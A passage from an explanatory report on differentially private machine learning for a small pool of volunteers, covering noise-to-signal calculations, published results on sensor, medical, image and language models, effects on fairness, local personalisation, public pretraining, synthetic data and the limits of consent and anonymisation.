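A multiplier of 5.74 gives ε = 1.5 + 6.5 = 8. Each number in the summed gradient then gets noise with a standard deviation of 5.74, and dividing by 34 leaves 0.17. That looks small, but there are 6,406 such numbers, and together they have a typical length of:

5.74 × √6,406 / 34 = 13.5

Before noise is added, the average gradient has a length of at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if all 34 volunteers' gradients point the same way. With 34,000 volunteers, the noise would have a length of 0.0135, but a pool of that size needs a δ below 1/34,000. Lowering δ to 0.00001 would raise the noise length to 0.016.

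The conversion rule slightly overestimates the privacy loss. For the 34 volunteers, the exact calculation behind the earlier tables gives a multiplier of 4.8 and a noise length of 11.3, which is still far more than the signal.

A single step is therefore almost all noise, but the steps add up. If the average gradient kept its full length and direction for 100 steps, the signal would total 100. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so its total length would be about 113. In general, for d parameters and M volunteers:

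total noise / largest possible total signal = √d / (μ × M)

Here μ is the distance between the two bell curves an attacker has to tell apart, so it depends only on ε and δ. The number of steps cancels out because a longer run needs proportionally more noise. The table gives this ratio for the phone model at δ = 0.00001.

| Volunteers | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
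| 340 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 3,400 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| 34,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0047 | 0.0014 |

A curator who wants the noise to be at most a tenth of the signal needs about 480 volunteers at ε = 8 and about 3,000 at ε = 1. These numbers are a rough guide to pool size and can't be converted into an accuracy figure. Real gradients shrink and change direction as the model improves, so the true signal is smaller than in the formula. But much of the noise changes the parameters in ways that barely affect the model's predictions.

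Accuracy also falls unevenly as noise increases. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) analysed a simplified image classifier and found that its error score worsens gradually, but its accuracy hardly changes until the noise passes a certain level and then drops quickly. A curator with a very small pool could therefore recruit more people for some time and see little benefit before accuracy suddenly improves.

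### An early test with 1,000 simulated participants

Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016), in *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, tested a person-level guarantee on activity recognition. Their method resembles PATE, but it adds the noise at a different point:

1. Each person trains a classifier on their own data and gives it to a trusted party.
2. The trusted party runs all the classifiers on unlabelled recordings and notes what share of them votes for each activity. These shares are called soft labels.
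3. It trains a single global classifier on the soft labels.
4. It adds noise to the finished parameters and releases the result.

Adding noise only at the end is practical here because the global classifier is linear and trained with a penalty on large weights. The linear form and the penalty together limit how much one person's data can change the finished parameters. Such a limit isn't possible for a neural network like the phone model.

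Majority voting can be extremely sensitive to one person. If the other votes are tied on every recording, that person decides every label and can produce an entirely different classifier. With soft labels, one vote among M changes each label by at most 1/M, so the method needs only 1/M as much noise.

For a classifier with two classes, Hamm and colleagues prove that the extra error caused by the noise is at most:

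4d² × (c + λ) × ln²(d/p) / (λ² × M² × ε²)

Here d is the number of inputs, λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty, c is a constant that depends on the error function, and p is the chance that the limit fails. The extra error falls with the square of M because the length of the noise is proportional to 1/(Mε), and near the bottom of a smooth curve the error rises with the square of the distance from the lowest point. Doubling the number of people therefore cuts the extra error to a quarter, if nothing else changes.

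The formula shows how the error falls, but its limit on the extra error is too high to be useful. With 50 inputs, 1,000 people, ε = 1 and the penalty the researchers used in their tests, that limit is about 12 million.

For the activity test, Hamm and colleagues used motion-sensor recordings of six activities. They simulated 1,000 participants with six recordings each and kept another 1,000 recordings as the unlabelled set. A classifier trained on everyone's pooled data without privacy protection was right about 90 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on a single participant's six recordings were right 47 per cent of the time on average.

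Without noise, the soft-label method reached 76 per cent accuracy. It stayed ahead of the single-participant classifiers until ε fell to about 1. The ε values here are replace-one values, with δ = 0. Majority voting started higher, at 79 per cent, but was already useless at ε = 10. An older method that averages the classifiers' parameters started at 67 per cent and, like soft labels, kept its lead until ε was about 1.

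The fall from 90 to 76 per cent comes from splitting the data among people who each train on six recordings, not from noise, so a curator who holds all the raw data can avoid it. The low score of 47 per cent also makes the private method look better by comparison, since the people in the 2017 phone study had about 150 recordings each rather than six. The simulated participants were probably too similar, because the researchers assigned recordings to them at random instead of keeping each real person's recordings together.

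The amount of noise in this method depends only on M × ε, where M is the number of participants. With 1,000 people, the method lost its advantage at ε ≈ 1, where the product is 1,000. With 34 volunteers, the same amount of noise would mean an ε of about 29, which guarantees almost no privacy. In a second test, on detecting network attacks, training with 20,000 simulated participants worked nearly as well as pooled training until ε fell to about 0.1. A simple model can therefore have strong person-level privacy with little loss of accuracy if the pool is large enough.

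### Sensor, medical and image data

More recent work on motion sensors uses larger models but gives weaker evidence about privacy. Sana (2026), in *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection*, trained a network to tell falls from ordinary movement. One of the datasets, MobiAct, is similar to the phone study's, with 57 people who generally carried a phone in a front trouser pocket. Sana reports F1 scores, which combine the share of falls the model detects with the share of its alarms that are real falls. A perfect score is 1.

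| Dataset | People | F1 without privacy | F1 with conventional private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SisFall | 38 | 0.933 | 0.837 |
| UP-Fall | 17 | 0.81 | 0.735 |
| MobiAct | 57 | 0.861 | 0.756 |

A loss of about 0.1 would matter to an elderly person who relies on the detector. But the protection behind these figures is doubtful. Sana reports record-level ε values between 12 and 35 for a variant that adds less noise to batches with many falls. That variant clips each batch's average gradient, not each record's, so it doesn't limit one record's influence as the ε calculation requires. The experiment shows that noise harms a fall detector, but not how much accuracy the detector would lose under a sound person-level guarantee.

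Medical results show a similar pattern. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* reviews 74 studies and finds that at an ε of about 1, training often fails or accuracy drops sharply. At an ε of about 10, several studies kept accuracy clinically acceptable by starting from a well-trained model and choosing a stable design. Chest X-ray and CT classifiers performed best. Models for tissue samples, skin images and disordered speech did worse, largely because their datasets were smaller or more varied.

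The review calls an ε of about 10 a strong guarantee, which is generous for patients who want to hide that they took part.

Even when data are plentiful, image classifiers trained privately and only on the private images are less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, the best such result in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* is 82.5 per cent accuracy at a record-level ε of 8, while ordinary training exceeds 95 per cent. On ImageNet, which is much larger and harder, the comparable private result is 39.2 per cent.

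Published figures of this kind tend to be optimistic. The same researchers retested 11 techniques that others had presented as record-setting. They reproduced all 11 original results, but only seven techniques delivered their full improvements on other datasets or models. Privacy noise makes results vary from run to run, so a single lucky run can look like progress. A curator has the same problem because the released model comes from one noisy run. Training several models and publishing the best uses the volunteers' data again, which the curator has to count in ε.

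### Language models

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how the loss of accuracy changes with the size of the model, the number of people and the amount of computing. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise. They measured noise with the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient when the clipping limit is 1. They used a privacy accountant to predict the results for other values of ε, batch sizes and numbers of people, assuming that each person contributes one passage of text.

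For the 34 phone volunteers, the noise-batch ratio is 4.8/34, or 0.14. The highest ratio in these experiments was about 0.016.

For the same amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. Private training at an ε between 1 and 10 also typically needs between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens of text per parameter, while ordinary training works well with about 20.

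More computing improves accuracy only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, that point is about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Beyond it, the curator needs data from more people or a larger ε. Raising ε alone also brings diminishing returns unless the curator uses larger batches.

Even a very weak privacy guarantee changes the best balance between the amount of training text and model size. At an ε of 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best balance was still closer to the balance at ε = 1 than to the balance for ordinary training.

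McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. No volunteer programme will reach that size. Fine-tuning is the realistic option for volunteers' messages, but McKenna and colleagues leave open how their results would change for it.

Google used these results to plan VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained privately from the start and released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The noise multiplier was only 0.61, and dividing it by the batch size gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.0000012, more than 100,000 times smaller than the ratio for the phone volunteers.

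The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the privacy unit is one sequence. Long documents fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A person whose details appear on many web pages therefore has much weaker protection. Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that a person-level guarantee would be better where the developer knows which data belong to whom.

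The team also tested for memorisation. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent of the text changed. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. ARC-E has easy science questions, SIQA has questions about social situations, and TriviaQA has general knowledge questions.

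| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss in accuracy varies widely between tasks. It is greatest on trivia questions, where the answer may appear in only a few training texts, and smallest on questions about social situations. VaultGemma used the data and training methods of the older Gemma 2, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between it and Gemma 3.

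VaultGemma still seems to be the largest finished language model trained privately from scratch and released. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first with a billion parameters, and Sinha's conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) still presented it as Google's example of private training at production scale. Tests of person-level guarantees often use smaller models. For example, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (October 2026) reported person-level fine-tuning of a 355-million-parameter model on emails.

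### Missing facts and invented ones

Language models often make something up when they haven't learned a fact. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how private training affects this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, using 512-token sequences as the privacy unit, and asked it to write articles from their titles. Another model then split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct.

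| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Most of the AI topics were newer than the model's original training data, so it could have learned little about them from that data. It also learned nothing measurable about them from private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the one between no privacy and ε = 16 on AI topics wasn't consistently significant. Five graduate students who checked a sample of the AI articles also found more errors with privacy. Among the better articles, the source text supported 54 per cent of claims without privacy and 32 per cent at ε = 16.

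Fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge. When Ramesh and colleagues asked the private and non-private versions about articles from the original training data, the two did about equally well.

VaultGemma, which was trained entirely with differential privacy, lost more accuracy. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although its training ended before those articles were written.

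This is partly because noise makes the model spread its probability over more candidates for the next word, some of which lead to false statements. Another experiment tested how often a fact has to appear before a smaller model learns it. The researchers invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated each one between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 training passes. Without noise, a pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at an ε of 13 or below it learned none.

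The guarantee is partly meant to keep the model from learning details that appear in only a few volunteers' records, such as Ana's phone number. The same limit keeps it from learning a fictional capital or a drug's correct dose from a few records, and it may fluently output a wrong dose.

The study also suggests that perplexity, a common measure of the accuracy lost to privacy protection, can miss factual errors. The privately fine-tuned models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one on the same topics, even though they got more facts wrong. The comparison of sampling records with sampling people used perplexity, so it may have missed a loss of factual accuracy.

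### Who loses most

Suppose Ana is the only one of the 34 volunteers with a severe limp. Her clipped gradient can shift each average by at most 1/34, so over 100 steps, what the model learns only from her adds up to at most 100/34, or 2.9. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.001, the accumulated noise in the direction of her contribution has a standard deviation of 10 × 4.8/34, or 1.4. The ratio of these two numbers is μ, or 2.08, which also limits how well an attacker can detect that she took part, so the model can learn more from Ana alone only if her participation also becomes easier to detect.

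Recruiting thousands of ordinary walkers doesn't help the model learn Ana's gait, because it shrinks her influence and the noise by the same factor. The model will learn her gait better only if more people who walk like her join, or if the curator accepts a larger μ. The participation argument leads to the same conclusion. If a model trained without Ana's data has a 5 per cent chance of recognising her gait well, then at ε = 1 her joining can raise that chance to at most about 14 per cent.

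*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) traces the evidence to 2019, when Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others, for example when classifying faces by age and gender. Clipping added to this disparity because it removed more from the gradients of small groups, which tended to be longer. Later studies found the effect even with slight imbalances and with weak privacy guarantees. A large group can also lose more accuracy than others if its data are more complicated.

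In healthcare, private training may reduce accuracy most for the people for whom an error is most serious. *Machine Learning for Healthcare Wearable Devices*, a review, cites work in which private training kept the common patterns but lost important information about dying patients and ethnic minorities.

Xu and Chen's theory helps explain why. Their upper limit on a group's error includes a part due to privacy, which is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data and to how strongly its distinguishing features stand out from the noise. If one recording in 34 shows a limp and the limp is as distinctive as an ordinary gait, the privacy part of the limit is 33 times as large for limping as for ordinary walking. Accuracy also falls for unusual examples within a large class, so an activity model could recognise walking well overall and still fail on a rare way of walking. The theory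 assumes that the noise is weaker than the features, which may not hold for a pool of 34.

Researchers disagree about whether better tuning would remove the inequality. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that private training need not treat groups less equally if the curator chooses settings such as the learning rate specifically for it, instead of copying them from ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets, mostly at a record-level ε of 5. Tuning often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness than copied settings did, but it didn't reliably remove the gap. The result can also depend on the measure of performance, which was AUC in the earlier study. On a dataset for predicting income, private training widened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in AUC. Tuning on the volunteers' data also uses up part of ε.

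A very small ε can make accuracy more equal across groups, because the model's guesses become closer to random for everyone. A curator who checks only the difference between groups could mistake the smaller gap for an improvement. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would show the drop, but a group with one volunteer has too few recordings for a reliable figure, and publishing it would expose that person's data again.

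## How can the lost accuracy be recovered?

In the two-stage design, each end user's device retrains the shared model, so it doesn't have to be accurate on its own. Retraining is post-processing, so it uses none of the volunteers' ε. It also needs no noise, since the end user's data and the personal model never leave the device. Retraining may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to noise, at least for end users who label some of their own data.

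### Retraining a noisy model

The closest test comes from federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send only changes to the model to a server, which averages them. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained shared models this way with and without clipping and noise, then retrained each one on individual participants' data. The tasks were predicting the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users and recognising CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 simulated participants. The table gives average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and its last row is calculated from the other three.

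| | Next word | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from private training, before retraining | 1.42 | 7.83 |
| Gain when participants retrain the private model | 2.12 | 6.83 |
| Gain when participants retrain the ordinary model | 2.32 | 2.98 |
| Loss from private training, after retraining | 1.62 | 3.98 |

Retraining improves ordinary models as well as private ones. When both were retrained, the accuracy lost to privacy halved for photographs but did not shrink for words. Yu and colleagues conclude that retraining makes up for the loss. This is true for words, and nearly true for photographs, only if the retrained private model is compared with an ordinary model that was not retrained.

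Retraining gave almost everyone a reason to use the shared model. Before retraining, 21 per cent of participants got better accuracy from a model trained only on their own posts than from the private word model. Afterwards, under 2 per cent did.

The test gives little evidence about a small pool, however. The people who retrained the model had also helped to train it, and there were 80,000 of them in the word test. The privacy was also very weak, and training failed with more noise. Yu and colleagues gave no ε, but the noise in the word test was only about a fifteenth of the largest change one participant could make to an average, which puts ε in the hundreds.

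Retraining a shared model locally can lose its benefit if the retraining must also be private. When several hospitals train a model together, each can add noise to its contributions to protect its patients. Liu and Smith (2023) explain in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* that averaging cancels much of this noise, but a hospital that then retrains alone has no other contributions to average with. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) reports one test in which the gap between private and ordinary training could widen quickly once local retraining began. Retraining on a user's phone avoids this problem as long as the personal model stays on the phone.

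No experiment seems to have trained a shared model privately on a few dozen volunteers and then measured how much accuracy retraining recovers for other people. Some work on activity recognition comes close. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) lists a model that combines differentially private training with two-step personalisation. *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021) found that keeping some of a model's layers on each device gave better accuracy and privacy than adding noise to what the devices sent. Both concern federated learning, where the people who train the model are normally also its users.

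The missing experiment would be small, because Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues used data from only 35 people. Repeating their test with a private shared model would show whether 20 labelled traces are still enough for the personal model to outperform the shared one. If noise erased everything the shared model had learned, an end user would in effect be training from scratch. The result could even be slightly worse, since Yu and colleagues suspect that a bad enough starting point hampers retraining.

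### Choosing how much to learn locally

If local learning costs no privacy, a designer can shift more of the learning to the device when noise is high. Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, worked out when this pays. In their simplest version, each person's model is the sum of a global set of parameters, w, which everyone shares, and a local set, θ (theta), which belongs to that person. Each step runs as follows:

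1. Each device computes gradients for w and θ from new examples.
2. It updates θ and keeps the result.
3. It clips the gradient for w and sends it to the server.
4. The server averages the clipped gradients, adds noise, updates w and publishes it.

α is the ratio of the step size for w to the step size for θ. If α is zero, w never changes, so all learning is local and perfectly private. If α is very large, nearly all learning happens in w.

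For N people with n examples each, Bietti and colleagues prove a limit of this form on the average extra error:

extra error ≤ statistical term (α, n, N) + privacy term (α, ε, N)

The statistical term generally shrinks as people supply more examples. The privacy term doesn't depend on n at all, but it disappears as α approaches zero. When all learning is global, the privacy term is, up to a constant:

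‖v‖ × G × √(d × ln(1/δ)) / (N × ε)

Here d is the number of global parameters, G is the largest possible gradient length, and ‖v‖ is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. The loss in accuracy depends on the number of parameters and the number of people in the same way as the noise-to-signal ratio given earlier.

The best α depends on how many examples each person has. In the simple case where one model would suit everyone, local learning wins once n exceeds roughly:

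N × (N − 1) × s² × ε² / (d × G² × ln(1/δ))

where s measures how much gradients vary between examples. Suppose s equals G, δ is 0.00001 and the model has the phone model's 6,406 parameters. At ε = 8, the threshold is about one example with 34 people, 100 examples with 340 people, and 10,000 with 3,400. At ε = 1, even 3,400 people give a threshold of only about 160, close to what the average participant in the phone study had.

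These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the theory leaves out constants and covers only convex problems, whose error has a single valley, while a neural network's error has many. Still, the figures agree with the earlier estimate that the noise far outweighs what a model of this size can learn from 34 people's data.

Bietti and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets. The first was artificial, with 1,000 people whose true parameters agreed on 95 of 100 inputs and differed slightly on the other five. Global learning improved fastest at first, then stalled even without noise, because no single model fitted everyone. With a lot of noise, purely local learning performed best after about 200 steps, when each person had supplied 2,000 examples.

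In the next test, models predicted which of 80 tags belonged on programming questions from 500 Stack Overflow users, each of whom had 300 to 500 training documents. An α of 10 worked best without noise, but models with a large α soon deteriorated with noise, and a small α then gave the best accuracy at reasonable levels of privacy.

The last dataset held handwritten digits from 1,000 people, with about 100 training images each. People write digits in similar ways, so purely local learning did poorly, and personalisation improved the balance between accuracy and privacy less than it had on Stack Overflow. Purely local learning did very badly when the researchers used a small neural network whose lower layers were global. Those layers have to learn from people's data how to turn an image into useful features, such as strokes and loops, and without global learning they kept their random starting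 values.

### The billboard model

Bietti and colleagues' method follows a pattern called the billboard model. A server computes a differentially private message from everyone's data and publishes it, as if on a billboard. Each person combines the message with their own data to make a personal model, which they keep private. If Ana takes part, everyone else could pool their data and personal models and still learn little about her, as long as she doesn't reveal her own data or model. Google describes the same arrangement in its design document for On-Device Personalization, a system for Android devices. Shared parameters get differential privacy before release, while parameters specific to one user don't need it because they stay on the device.

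The server can learn a way of summarising the inputs instead of a finished model. In *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025) assume that the same method can reduce everyone's d inputs to k much more informative numbers, and that people differ only in how those numbers lead to an answer. The server learns this method privately, and each person then fits just k parameters to their own data.

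For linear regression with N people and m records each, the extra error is at most about:

d² × k / (N² × ε²) + d / (N × m) + k / m

This leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on how varied the people are. Only the first part comes from privacy, and ten times as many people would cut it to a hundredth. It is roughly d × k times smaller than in the best earlier result, from 2021. If the phone model's 43 inputs could be reduced to five numbers, that factor would be about 215. The last part is the error from fitting one person's k parameters, so an end user would need enough data to estimate five numbers rather than 43. Real sensor data won't fit the assumptions exactly, but the result suggests that a curator with few volunteers should ask them for a compact summary and leave the rest to the device.

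In most of this work, the same people supply the data behind the message and personalise it. In the volunteer design, end users personalise the message but supply none of the data behind it, so only volunteers need the guarantee, and ordinary differential privacy is enough. This makes the privacy argument simpler but accuracy harder to predict, because the limits above apply to the average error over the people who supplied the data. A summary learned from healthy volunteers in their twenties may leave out whatever distinguishes the walk of an 80-year-old end user, and retraining k numbers would not recover it.

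*Sample-Efficient Personalization* (Pal, Varshney and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the volunteer design, because people can either contribute to the central model or just learn their own parameters locally. Each person's model combines a few shared patterns with a small number of exceptions where that person is unusual. For a linear model with idealised data, the number of examples a person needs depends on the number of shared patterns and exceptions, not on the much larger number of inputs.

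### Starting from public data

Features can also come from public data. The curator trains a model on public data without noise, which is called pretraining, and then fine-tunes it on volunteers' data with DP-SGD. The earlier ratio of noise to signal shows why this helps. If training has to move the parameters a distance D, the noise that builds up along the way has a length of about:

D × √d / (μ × M)

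where d is the number of parameters in training, M is the number of volunteers and μ depends only on ε and δ. Good pretraining reduces D, because the model starts close to where it needs to go. It also reduces d, because the curator can freeze the layers that compute features and train only those above them.

If the phone model could learn a good middle layer from public recordings, only the 774 parameters of the output layer would need to be trained on volunteers' data. For the same distance, the noise would fall by about two-thirds. Keeping the noise to a tenth of the largest possible signal would take about 170 volunteers instead of 480 at ε = 8, and about 1,000 instead of 3,000 at ε = 1.

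Pretraining on images from the web greatly improves accuracy on standard tests. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022), a critical review of this approach, compares results on ImageNet. Private training from scratch reaches only about 39 per cent accuracy at ε = 8, while private fine-tuning after pretraining on 4 billion web images reaches 86.8 per cent at ε = 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained only on ImageNet.

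Fine-tuning a large language model still usually takes at least tens of thousands of privacy units (here, volunteers), according to *How to DP-fy Your Data*. With only a few hundred volunteers, accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well the public data match the private task. The curator can't freely inspect their data to find the best match, because the choice itself may reveal something about the volunteers.

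*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, from October 2026, describes a way to make this choice privately:

1. The curator trains a small model on each public dataset.
2. The curator divides the volunteers into two groups.
3. Using DP-SGD on one group's data, the curator finds the weighted mix of the small models' predictions that best fits those data.
4. The curator pretrains the final model on the public datasets in the same proportions.
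5. The curator fine-tunes it with DP-SGD on the other group's data.

Step 3 learns only one number for each public dataset, so it needs far less noise than training a model would. Each volunteer's data go into only one of the two private steps, so the overall ε is the larger of the two steps' values, not their sum.

The researchers tried this on emails from 148 Enron employees, treating all of one person's emails as a single privacy unit. The public data were 16 collections of public-domain and openly licensed text. The model had 355 million parameters, and private fine-tuning changed only its last layers. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

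| Choice of public data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of each | 19.88 | 19.18 | 18.24 |
| Private choice, using 30% of the data | 16.78 | 16.44 | 15.71 |

Choosing the public data well helped more than raising ε from 1 to 5, even though it left less private data for fine-tuning. With data from only 12 employees at ε = 2, the method found proportions close to those it would have found without noise. Few other person-level results come from a pool this close in size to a volunteer programme's. However, the model is small by current standards, and a model with low perplexity can still make factual errors.

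### The dispute over public data

Public pretraining doesn't reduce the volunteers' privacy, but it may reduce other people's. Tramèr and colleagues object that data on the web are often public only in the sense that anyone can reach them. They give the example of Peter W., a real person whose phone number GPT-2 could complete because it had once appeared in a document online. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertise the result as privacy-preserving, and the model could still reveal Peter's number. GPT-2's training data also included a long chat about politics whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it.

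One possible answer is to tell people more clearly that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this would work, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when there is only one kind of data. They would prefer public sources that are carefully curated or come with explicit consent. The openly licensed text in the 2026 experiment partly meets that standard, although a licence to copy a document doesn't mean that everyone named in it agreed. A curator could also fine-tune VaultGemma on volunteers' messages, because Google trained it privately on its web data too. But VaultGemma is a much weaker starting model, and its guarantee covers sequences of text rather than people.

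They also question how much the impressive results prove. All ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 are also in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the "private" pictures. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, classified 96.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without any training on them, which amounts to an ε of zero. Sensitive data may be much less like the web. BASIC-L, another web-trained model, scored only 59.6 per cent on a medical-image test, just above guessing.

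Some evidence now suggests that public pretraining is useful for sensitive data. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models pretrained on general images and then fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays did nearly as well as the best non-private models. They note that the study didn't include private training from scratch, so it couldn't show how much the pretraining had helped. The 2026 experiments made that comparison for X-rays and found that pretraining on other hospitals' X-rays improved the average result. Choosing the pretraining data privately at least doubled the improvement in most cases. But those "public" X-rays came from patients, so using them makes the worry about sensitive data worse.

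For a volunteer programme, the match between public and private data probably matters most for unusual people. Public recordings of ordinary walkers could train a model to recognise a step, but they are unlikely to contain many severe limps, and a clinic recruits volunteers because such data are scarce.

Tramèr and colleagues' remaining objection applies directly to the two-stage design. Pretraining works best with very large models, which end users can't run on their own devices. End users would have to send their data to a server, so the curator would protect the volunteers' privacy but expose the end users' data. In 2022, the best private ImageNet models had over 250 million parameters, while a language model designed for phones had about 25 million. The objection is much weaker now that Apple runs models with billions of parameters on its devices, but it still applies to cheap wearables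 and to tasks that only the largest models can do.

A curator who uses public pretraining should therefore describe the guarantee narrowly, as covering what volunteers gave and nothing else in the model.

### Sharing artificial data instead of a model

The curator can also use the volunteers' privacy budget, ε, to generate artificial records that resemble the real ones, and then train the shared model on those. If the generation procedure is differentially private, any later use of the artificial records is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss.

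Artificial data is most useful when the curator doesn't yet know what model to build. The curator can try any number of designs on it without using up more ε, as each trial on the real data would. Staff can read, label and correct the artificial records, which they often can't do with the originals. The curator can also use ordinary training software for a model that is too large to train privately. If phones can run a better model in two years, the curator can train it on the same records without going back to the volunteers.

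Artificial data can also give attackers less to work with. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that the curator can delete or lock away the model that generated the records, so nobody outside can probe it. In the two-stage design, end users' devices still receive a shared model that an attacker can probe, but that model can't reveal more about the volunteers than the artificial records would.

Generating synthetic records privately still requires noise. The generator has to capture everything about the data that might matter later, which is usually harder than learning a single task. For text, the best current method is to fine-tune a large language model with differential privacy and have it write the records, so this method also needs data from tens of thousands of people.

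Simple tables of numbers are easier to synthesize. The leading methods choose useful statistics, measure them with noise and build records that match the noisy measurements. For the phone data, a curator could measure the average of each of the 43 inputs for each of the six activities, which is 258 numbers instead of 6,406 parameters. With 34 volunteers at ε = 8, the noise would be about 0.28 times the largest possible signal instead of 1.4 times. But records built only from these averages would lose the relationships between inputs, and measuring those as well would bring back much of the noise.

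People who use artificial records also need to know how those records can mislead them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* cites an interview study in which researchers and data scientists liked the prospect of wider access to data but feared that the noise would lead people to false conclusions. Before release, a curator can test a model trained on artificial records against the volunteers' real data, but publishing the score or using it to choose between models uses up more of the volunteers' privacy budget, ε.

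## Would consent, anonymisation or a weaker defence be enough?

If the noise added to protect volunteers' privacy makes a fall detector miss more falls, the detector's users are worse off. A curator therefore has good reason to look for an alternative that reduces accuracy less before turning to differential privacy.

### Consent

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues assume that the curator gets the volunteers' informed consent and pays them appropriately. People accept larger risks in drug trials, and stopping them can be patronising. Consent may well be enough when taking part is harmless and the data aren't sensitive. If a company's employees record themselves walking round the office and don't mind who knows it, adding noise would protect them from very little.

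The argument is weaker for a clinic's patients. A patient who lets a curator train a model on a recording hasn't thereby agreed to let strangers work out who made it. To cover both, a consent form would have to tell patients that anyone who installs the app may be able to detect that they took part, that nobody knows how likely this is, and that the curator can't undo it if attacks improve. Some patients would still sign, but they would be accepting a risk of unknown size.

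Volunteers also face unequal risks. Ana's limp makes her much easier to detect than an ordinary walker, and she can't know how much easier because that depends on who else joins. A flat fee therefore underpays her for the extra risk. If volunteers contribute messages, people like Bob, who only received them, have not consented.

A model may itself be personal data in law, according to arguments cited in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020). *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects attack success at low false-positive rates with the European test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single a person out. If a model makes that reasonably likely, its curator may need a legal basis for sending it to every device, as well as for collecting the data.

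Differential privacy doesn't replace consent, but it lets the consent form state a limit on how much joining can raise the chance of any bad consequence from the model's release.

### Anonymisation before training

The simplest anonymisation removes names, addresses and account numbers. This helps if someone steals the data, but it doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attacker already has Ana's record and doesn't need her name on the curator's copy.

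A stronger method, k-anonymity, makes each record identical to at least k − 1 others in every feature that could help identify someone. Ages of 31, 32 and 34 might all become "31–34". Someone who knows Ana's age and job then has at most a 1/k chance of picking out her record. The method can still reveal her illness if all the records that match hers list the same one.

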